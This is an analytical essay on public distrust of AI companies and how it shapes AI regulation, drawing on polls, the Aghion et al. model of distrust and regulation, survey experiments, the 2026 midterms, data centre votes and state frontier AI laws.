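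He concluded that a cheerful advertising campaign would not help, because most people now think it is deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." Until then, he thought, companies should be honest about the risks. He accepted that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world.

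The polls partly support this diagnosis, since distrust of tech leaders is long-standing and extends to business and government. But the diagnosis also suits an AI executive, because it puts most of the blame on other people and earlier decades. It can't easily explain why young adults' trust in businesses' use of AI fell by a third in one year.

An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies deliver medical advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. She expected people to judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy and who ends up with the power. Morning Consult's data support her comparison. Among people who know the brands, an average of 25.9% distrust makers of prescription medicines and 25.5% distrust AI brands.

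Amodei's remedy may leave out benevolence, one of Mayer and colleagues' three parts of trust. A cure for cancer would mainly demonstrate ability, and the public already gives AI companies some credit for that. In Morning Consult's survey, 30% agreed that the companies are advancing medical and scientific research, more than twice the share who thought them sincere about limiting harm. Keeping a promise would also show integrity. But a company could cure a disease, charge a fortune for the treatment and lobby against safety rules, and people would be right not to trust it with their interests.

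The Next Web also pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a price that depended on such results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with Amodei on another point, arguing that AI must be widely shared and open. Neither reply shows that Amodei is wrong about the causes of distrust. LeCun's argument is about power, which matters even to people who think every executive means well.

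### Zuckerberg's manifesto

Zuckerberg responded with optimism. In July 2026, Meta began a publicity campaign with a video that declared, "Call us optimists, call us dreamers", according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). On 10 August, he published a 6,500-word manifesto, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that he was surprised to find discussion among AI developers "so filled with doom" and could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

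His main argument is that AI is dangerous mainly when one company, government or machine has too much of it. A person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer if everyone had one. He therefore wants to give powerful AI to everybody and let people and institutions check one another. The argument is stronger for lawyers, who can counter each other, than for biological weapons, where one attacker could do enormous damage before anyone else's AI could help.

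The manifesto includes some promises that outsiders can check. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Users will get a private mode that even Meta can't see into. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that a new fund would start with $1 billion for communities near Meta's data centres. These promises are better evidence than a video, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so he can replace a board that refuses to approve a model he wants to release.

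Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objected that the policies in Zuckerberg's manifesto happen to match Meta's commercial interests. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also contrasted the manifesto's praise of democracy with Meta's conduct in Louisiana. Zuckerberg cites a data centre there as a model because the tax revenue paid for $50,000 bonuses for teachers. It is a matter of record that officials negotiated the project under dozens of non-disclosure agreements, with no public meeting before it was announced. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* interpreted the manifesto as a defence against the backlash, which is a guess about his motives.

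Zuckerberg also treats use as proof of trust. He writes that people won't adopt AI agents they don't trust, so by the time billions of people use and scrutinise them, companies will have solved the problem of making AI serve individuals. But Americans have been using chatbots more while trusting AI companies less, and billions of people use Facebook and Instagram. People may adopt a product they don't trust because it is useful or free, or because their friends and employers already use it.

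### Whether the distrust is accurate

Few people can be judging these leaders on their companies' safety work, good or bad. About half of American voters had not heard of Anthropic in March 2026, so they can't have known that it had a safety framework and safety teams, or that it had weakened the framework a month earlier.

The public has good reason to distrust platform companies, since courts have found that Meta misled its users. It also has reason to distrust frontier AI companies, because several relaxed their promises about dangerous models as those promises began to constrain them. Polls are a less accurate guide to which leaders deserve more trust. Amodei and Zuckerberg have very different records on warnings, regulation and disclosure, but young people's trust in Zuckerberg is five points higher than their trust in Amodei. A company that accepts a costly delay gets little public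 credit because few people hear about it.

More publicity might not solve this, because people discount what companies say about themselves. In 2003, the marketing researchers Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier published experiments in which people judged a company more harshly if it claimed purely public-spirited motives for something that obviously benefited it too. They judged it less harshly if it admitted the benefit. An AI company may therefore be more believable if it says, as Amodei has, that its caution also helps it recruit staff and win customers than if it claims to be making a pure sacrifice.

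Apologies work better for some failings than for others. In experiments by the management scholar Peter Kim and colleagues (2004), people watched a job applicant respond to an accusation about a faulty tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but less when the accusation was dishonesty, because apologizing confirmed it. Amodei's admission that AI companies haven't delivered is an apology for slow results, which are a failure of competence. Meta is mostly accused of dishonesty, and neither an apology nor a denial helps much when a company's own documents contradict it.

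These experiments concern ordinary companies and job applicants, and opinions of famous executives may be harder to change. A direct test would give randomly chosen people the same account of a delayed AI model, attributed to the chief executive for some and to an independent auditor for others. It would then compare their trust in the company with that of people who read nothing. If only the auditor's version raised trust, a company would gain more trust by allowing independent audits than by advertising.

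## How distrust affects AI policy

Many voters who distrust technology leaders also distrust the government that would write the rules for their companies. In Pew's November survey, elected officials did about as badly as technology leaders. An economic theory from 2010 explains why people who distrust both may still want regulation.

### Why people ask corrupt officials for more rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) tries to explain why people in countries with bad governments tend to want more government control of the economy, not less. Its model divides people into the civic, who avoid harming others, and the uncivic, who don't, and explains the pattern in four steps.

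1. Anyone can open a business that produces between 0 and 1 unit of goods. An uncivic owner's business also harms the community, for example by polluting, and the harm is greater than anything the business could produce.
2. People vote on whether businesses need a permit.
3. Officials can't tell which applicants are civic. Civic officials therefore refuse everybody, while uncivic officials sell permits for bribes.
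4. If the bribe is *b*, only a fraction 1 − *b* of uncivic applicants can afford it, so an official's income is proportional to *b*(1 − *b*). That is highest when *b* is ½. Civic applicants refuse to pay.

Suppose everybody is uncivic and each business does 2 units of harm. Without permits, everyone opens a business. The average business produces 0.5 units and does 2 units of harm, a net loss of 1.5 per person. With permits, every official is corrupt, but only the more productive half of the applicants can pay the bribe. Per person, their businesses produce 0.375 units and do 1 unit of harm, a net loss of 0.625. Corrupt regulation still leaves a loss, but a smaller one, because it keeps out half of the harmful businesses. A complete ban would reduce the loss to zero, so people want even more control than they have.

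If a share *α* of people are civic and each uncivic business does harm *e*, the result per person is about ½ − (1 − *α*)*e* without permits and ½(1 − *α*)²(¾ − *e*) with them. The term (1 − *α*) is squared because, with permits, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official.

| Share of people who are civic | Result without permits | Result with permits | Better choice |
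|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.50 | 0.00 | No permits |
| 80% | +0.10 | −0.03 | No permits |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | Permits |
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 | Permits |

With these numbers, people vote for permits once more than about 27% of them are uncivic.

The rules then influence how people behave. Under a permit system, an uncivic person can buy a permit and collect bribes as an official, while a civic person does neither. Parents who expect such a system have a reason to raise uncivic children. Without permits, civic people do slightly better because the model gives them a small advantage in production. A society can therefore settle into either of two stable states in which people's expectations turn out to be right, one with trust and few rules and the other with distrust, heavy rules and corruption.

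The model fits AI only loosely, because a handful of companies train the most capable systems and their conduct doesn't depend on how a whole population raises its children. But its first conclusion applies well, since someone who expects AI companies to do serious harm can sensibly prefer a clumsy regulator to none. The second conclusion is more speculative for AI. It would mean that executives who expect strict rules whatever they do have less reason to be careful voluntarily.

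### Evidence from 57 countries

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries using surveys from 1981 to 2003. Differences in how much people distrust one another accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Countries where more people had no confidence in major companies also required more steps, after adjusting for income, education and population.

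Individuals followed the same pattern, but weakly. People with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for government responsibility. In former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were 3.2 percentage points more likely to think a planned economy could be preferable to a market one. Distrust of foreign companies made more difference (7.8 points), but the model was built to explain why people who distrust the government would still favor a planned economy.

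The relationship between distrust and regulation doesn't hold among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with distrust causing regulation but doesn't prove it. A country's legal tradition, for example, could influence both. The number of steps needed to open a shop or factory is also a poor guide to how a government will treat a few very large AI developers.

### What people choose when they compare AI rules

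*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the features varied at random, this design, called a conjoint experiment, makes it possible to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

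People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only 2.9 points more likely if a government developed the rules instead of technology firms.

| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation (points) | Advantage of governments over technology firms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
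| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 |

Americans gave six times as much weight to the purpose of the rules as to who would develop them. For rules about AI at work, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between governments and companies.

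The survey also asked whether AI needs regulation at all. The average answer was 5.3 on a seven-point scale. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points above those who saw it as a low risk, after allowing for age, education, politics and other differences. Distrust of technology firms did not raise support for regulation. If anything, people who trusted the firms supported it slightly more.

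Lundgren and Tallberg say in their main text that trust in technology firms is not significantly associated with support, but their supplementary results are mixed. In the main statistical model, high trust is associated with 0.133 points more support, with a standard error of 0.080. This estimate is 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, although the published table marks it as significant. A second model predicts only whether a person agrees that AI needs regulation. Its coefficient for high trust is 0.262 with a standard error of 0.116, which is significant at the 5% level and means that people with high trust have about 30% higher odds of agreeing.

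Distrust could still increase support for regulation indirectly, by making AI seem riskier. These models would miss that effect because they hold perceived risk constant. People who distrust technology companies do tend to see more risk (the correlation between trust and perceived risk is −0.37). But the simple correlation between trust in the companies and support for regulation, which includes any indirect effect, is positive and only 0.04. Distrust of technology companies therefore barely predicts support for AI regulation in these seven countries.

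*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 government survey of 1,506 people in Germany using a Bayesian network, which maps how answers help to predict one another. The survey didn't ask about trust in companies, so the study can't test whether distrust affects support for regulation. But around 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI, which leaves little room for distrust to increase support. Opinions of the European Union's planned rules explained 33% of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements, voting intention 13% and having seen AI in the media 12%. Even among those who considered the EU's rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements. Fear of uncontrollable AI explained very little of the variation in whether people wanted a law, but 88% of the variation in whether they thought the EU's rules were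 appropriate, too strict or too weak.

### Who should regulate

The international pattern that Aghion and colleagues found is compatible with the conjoint experiment if distrust affects people's choice of regulator more than their support for regulation. Nearly everyone, trusting or distrusting, already wants some regulation, so trust can't explain that support. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a collection of polls from an American group that campaigns for regulation, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules.

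A comparison in Lundgren and Tallberg's study supports this reading. People with low trust in technology companies preferred government control more strongly than people with high trust, who still slightly preferred it. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and warn that it is tentative.

American polls suggest that distrust of technology companies turns voters against self-regulation more than it leads them to support any particular regulator. In an August 2023 YouGov poll listed by Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI. So at least 26% neither trusted executives to regulate themselves nor supported the agency. Some of these voters may have been unsure, and others may have trusted the federal government no more than they trusted technology companies.

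Voters also disagree about which level of government should take charge. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 52% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the federal government should lead. But in a May 2025 poll for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, voters trusted states over the federal government by more than three to one. The wording may explain much of the difference, because a person can want one national rule and still trust their state more than Congress to write a good one. The second poll also came out when Congress was considering a ban on state rules, and asked about that ban.

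Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said so, including 53% of Republicans, while 8% said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI's effects on the country to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little. That group is presumably less suspicious of the industry than most, so its support for more regulation must have causes other than distrust.

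### The November 2026 midterms

Public distrust like this can last for years without producing a law, because politicians can safely ignore a majority view if few people vote on it. The 2023 poll showed overwhelming distrust of self-regulation, but Congress had still passed no general AI safety law by the midterm elections of November 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* describes the national AI framework that the White House released in March 2026 as focused on overriding state rules.

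Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology, but Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

Two figures appear to support The Information. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis showing that Democrats in more than 130 races for federal office or state governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, which suggests that their campaigns expected voters to care about the issue.

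But neither figure shows that AI changed the result. A lifelong Democrat who worries about AI can truthfully call it a major factor even if they would have voted Democratic anyway. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of the effect on household electricity bills. Blue Rose, a Democratic polling firm quoted in Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, found that voters experience the cost of living and the rise of AI as "one unified threat". A candidate who promises cheaper electricity by restricting data centres can win votes from people who have no opinion about any chief executive's character.

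Distrust of technology leaders was present in the campaign, but the evidence that it influenced many votes is weak. Even if it didn't, voters who were angry about prices or the president elected a Congress that is more likely to regulate AI, and Hashim expects strong legislation to have a much better chance as a result. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

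President Trump can still block a bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The day after the vote, Hashim reported that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. The agreement between the parties' voters is therefore important. If Republican legislators begin to fear the 53% of their voters who think the government has done too little, distrust could matter more in 2027 than it did in the election.

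### Opposition to data centres

The public has affected AI most clearly through local votes on data centres. In November 2026, 40 of 41 such ballot measures went against the industry, according to Gage. Merchant reports that voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, and that voters in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operational conditions for large technology companies that want tax breaks.

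The result of 40 out of 41 exaggerates how united the country is. Local measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so voters in those 41 places were probably more hostile to data centres than average. The industry can also lose nearly every vote without voters being nearly unanimous. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, so about 70% of those who took a side were opposed. If every town voted in that proportion, the industry would lose every measure.

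Many of these voters object to data centres for reasons that don't depend on the companies' motives. A data centre uses a great deal of power and water, makes noise and employs few people once it is built. Residents might object just as strongly if a company they admired owned it. Distrust matters when a developer promises, for instance, that electricity bills won't rise or that a town will gain lasting jobs, because residents who don't believe the company have little reason to accept its offer. Secret negotiations like those over Meta's data centre in Louisiana make such suspicion reasonable.

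A developer could separate these causes by offering similar towns the same data centre on different terms. In some towns it would promise to cover any rise in electricity bills, and in others it would put the money in an account that the town controls. If the second offer won far more votes, distrust would be an important cause of the opposition. If both offers failed equally, residents would be opposing the building itself.

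The votes could be expensive for the industry. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Yet Revell reports that analysts expected spending on AI to remain strong in 2027. If one county delays a project, the company may simply build it in another.

Even a successful ban doesn't regulate AI the way most voters say they want. It doesn't require companies to test models or report accidents, and it affects careful and careless developers alike. A shortage of computing power could slow the most dangerous research, or companies could respond by giving research priority over customers. People who distrust AI companies can act most easily through local government, but it has few powers over what the companies' models do.

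### State laws

State legislators have been much more active than Congress. They introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, ranging from simple disclosure rules to compulsory safety tests and bans on new data centres. Because introducing a bill is easy, the number is a better guide to what legislators think voters care about than to what becomes law.

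Three states have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

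After vetoing the stricter SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics and policy specialists for advice, and California's eventual law, SB 53, drew on their recommendations about transparency. Polls before the veto mostly found that Californians supported SB 1047, though the margin depended heavily on how the pollster described the bill. The weaker SB 53 passed once leading companies found its terms acceptable. Distrust was present throughout, but it doesn't explain why one bill failed and the other passed.

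In New York, Alex Bores argued that his RAISE Act would counter companies' incentives to release dangerous models, according to Transformer's *We’re all behind The Curve*. This is the constraint view's argument for regulation, and it holds even if every executive is sincere. In his campaign for Congress, Bores appealed more openly to distrust. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* quotes his promise to "stand up to the political influence" of people who want nothing to happen, meaning the industry's campaign donors. A legislator can thus use one argument to design a law and another to win votes for it. The industry campaigned to defeat the act, which became law in a milder form.

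Illinois's annual audit requirement is the best sign that distrust has shaped the content of an AI law. A published safety framework shows outsiders what a company has promised, but they mostly have to trust the company to follow it. An annual audit is useful mainly to people who don't want to rely on that trust. The requirement also matches public opinion. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI products for safety. But legislators often start from another state's law and add to it, and an audit is an obvious addition. Without a record of why Illinois legislators chose it, distrust is a plausible but unproven cause.

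Whether a state passed these laws also seems to have depended more on which party held power, and on whether a determined legislator took up the subject, than on how much voters distrusted technology companies. People distrust these companies across the country, and majorities in both parties want more regulation, but the states that passed the laws, California, New York and Illinois, all had Democratic governors and legislatures.

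### Juries

Public distrust can affect technology companies through jury verdicts, without new legislation. Jurors come from the same population that gives technology leaders such low ratings, and a juror who already thinks Meta lies will more readily believe a damaging document. Lawyers on both sides question possible jurors to remove the most prejudiced, but they can't exclude everyone who holds an attitude that most of the country shares.

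Prejudice alone doesn't seem to explain the 2026 verdicts against Meta. The Los Angeles jury distinguished between two unpopular companies, blaming Meta more than YouTube, and a New Mexico judge sitting without a jury also ruled against Meta. The internal documents would probably have persuaded many people with no earlier opinion of the company.

Distrust may have had more influence on Meta's settlement with the states, because a company deciding whether to settle has to guess how jurors will react. If Meta's lawyers expected a hostile jury, public distrust strengthened the states' position even though the jurors never voted. The lawsuit led Meta to accept daily time limits for teenagers that are stricter than anything Congress had imposed despite years of unfavourable polls.

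### Warnings dismissed as hype

Distrust can also make regulation harder by causing people to ignore insiders who know about a danger. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. If she believes executives would warn her 90% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, a warning raises her estimate to 53%. But if she suspects executives of using fear as advertising, she may think they would still warn her 90% of the time about a real danger, but also 80% of the time about a harmless model. The same warning then raises her estimate only to 22%, even if the executive is telling the truth.

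The same suspicion can hurt employees who have nothing to sell. People who assume that everyone at an AI company is promoting it will miss the difference between Jacob Coxon, who resigned before receiving any Anthropic shares, and an executive who is preparing to sell some.

Distrust doesn't seem to make most of the public dismiss warnings about AI, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted technology companies less saw more risk in it. Dismissing warnings is probably a bigger problem among officials and commentators, who constantly hear competing claims about AI and have to decide which to act on. David Sacks, for one, was in a position to influence federal policy when he accused Anthropic of using fear for its own ends.

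Some critics dismiss AI companies' warnings as insincere but still cite them as a reason to regulate. Public Citizen argues that the companies' years of talk about catastrophe and lost jobs show how little they cared about the public, and concludes that the country needs stronger rules. Whether voters believe the warnings may not matter much for a general law, but it matters more when a specific danger needs a quick response and only company staff have seen it.

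### Supporters of regulation under suspicion

Legislators who distrust technology companies can attribute a company's position on an AI law to self-interest whether it supports or opposes the law, so they would do better to examine who bears the costs. The main duties in New York's act fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which makes it poorly suited to shutting out small competitors, whatever its supporters hoped.

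Campaigners for AI regulation also face suspicion about their motives. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. In 2024, critics accused him of promoting a bill that would bring Gray Swan business, and he gave up his shares in the company. This answered the charge more convincingly than a denial could have, but the bill's opponents had already spent time on his finances that they could have spent on the bill's contents.

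Fear of such accusations can also prevent compromises. Some advocates have considered supporting a federal law that would override state AI rules in exchange for national safety requirements. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues against such a deal, partly because it would confirm critics' image of safety advocates as "in bed with industry" and make future allies wary of them. The article also argues that the deal has little chance of passing, since each exception that Democrats demand is likely to lose Republican votes. But if a good deal became possible, advocates might have to refuse it to protect their reputation.

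Distrust may also deprive governments of expertise. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model or investigated how one escaped its controls. A regulator that refuses to hire these companies' former staff will struggle to tell whether an incident report leaves out something important, but one that hires them freely may adopt their former employers' assumptions. Requiring new officials to sell their company shares and keeping them off cases that involve their old employer would reduce this risk. Officials can also gather evidence from company staff without letting them make the decisions, as the UK's AI Security Institute does when it tests companies' models and publishes its own conclusions.

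### Distrust of the regulator

People who distrust companies often distrust governments too. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, the correlation between trust in companies and trust in government was 0.44. Trust in government had no significant effect on whether people wanted AI regulation, much as Aghion and colleagues' theory would suggest. But people with little trust in government had a weaker preference for putting government, rather than technology firms, in control.

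This may help explain why the three state laws rely so much on publication, incident reports and audits. None of them requires an official's approval before a company releases a model. A regulator that can only collect documents is less dangerous in the wrong hands than one that can ban a product, but also less useful if a company ignores an obvious danger. Companies' lobbying against stronger powers is at least as good an explanation, and lobbying and distrust reinforce each other when an industry campaign warns voters about bureaucrats.

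Many Americans support strong government powers over AI. In a January 2025 poll for Transformer, listed by Public Citizen, 73% supported safety requirements for advanced models that included approval by a government board before release, with equal support from Democrats and Republicans. But in a Fox News poll that December, only one in ten voters thought the president should regulate AI. Together, these polls suggest that voters could accept an authority able to block a model as long as no politician controlled it. Such an authority is harder to create when officials act as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models under rules that officials would not explain.

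### How companies respond

Distrust gives companies a reason to be more open, because people who doubt a company's promises may still believe an auditor. It also gives them a reason to spend more on advertising and to hide faults, since a suspicious public will take every disclosed fault as proof of bad character. There are examples of both. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Meta agreed to independent audits, though only as part of a settlement. Public Citizen, a critic of the companies, accuses major AI companies of responding with massive lobbying and "phony" coalitions designed to fool advocates.

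Companies can also try to avoid the people who object. Hashim reports that after the data centre votes, Elon Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". According to The Information, Nvidia's answer to the backlash is a plan to refit old telephone buildings. Using an existing building may spare neighbours a large construction project, but it doesn't persuade anyone that the company will handle AI responsibly.

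A company has little to gain from openness if the public can't distinguish it from its competitors, and the polls on Amodei and Zuckerberg suggest that many people can't. This resembles the bad outcome in Aghion and colleagues' model, where people expect misconduct from everyone, so behaving well isn't worthwhile.

A disclosure law reduces this problem by making every large developer report serious incidents. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the law's effect will depend on whether companies caught violating it also lose customers. Distrust could help if customers and investors punish proven concealment more than honest reporting. If they punish both equally, companies will still have good reason to hide what they can.
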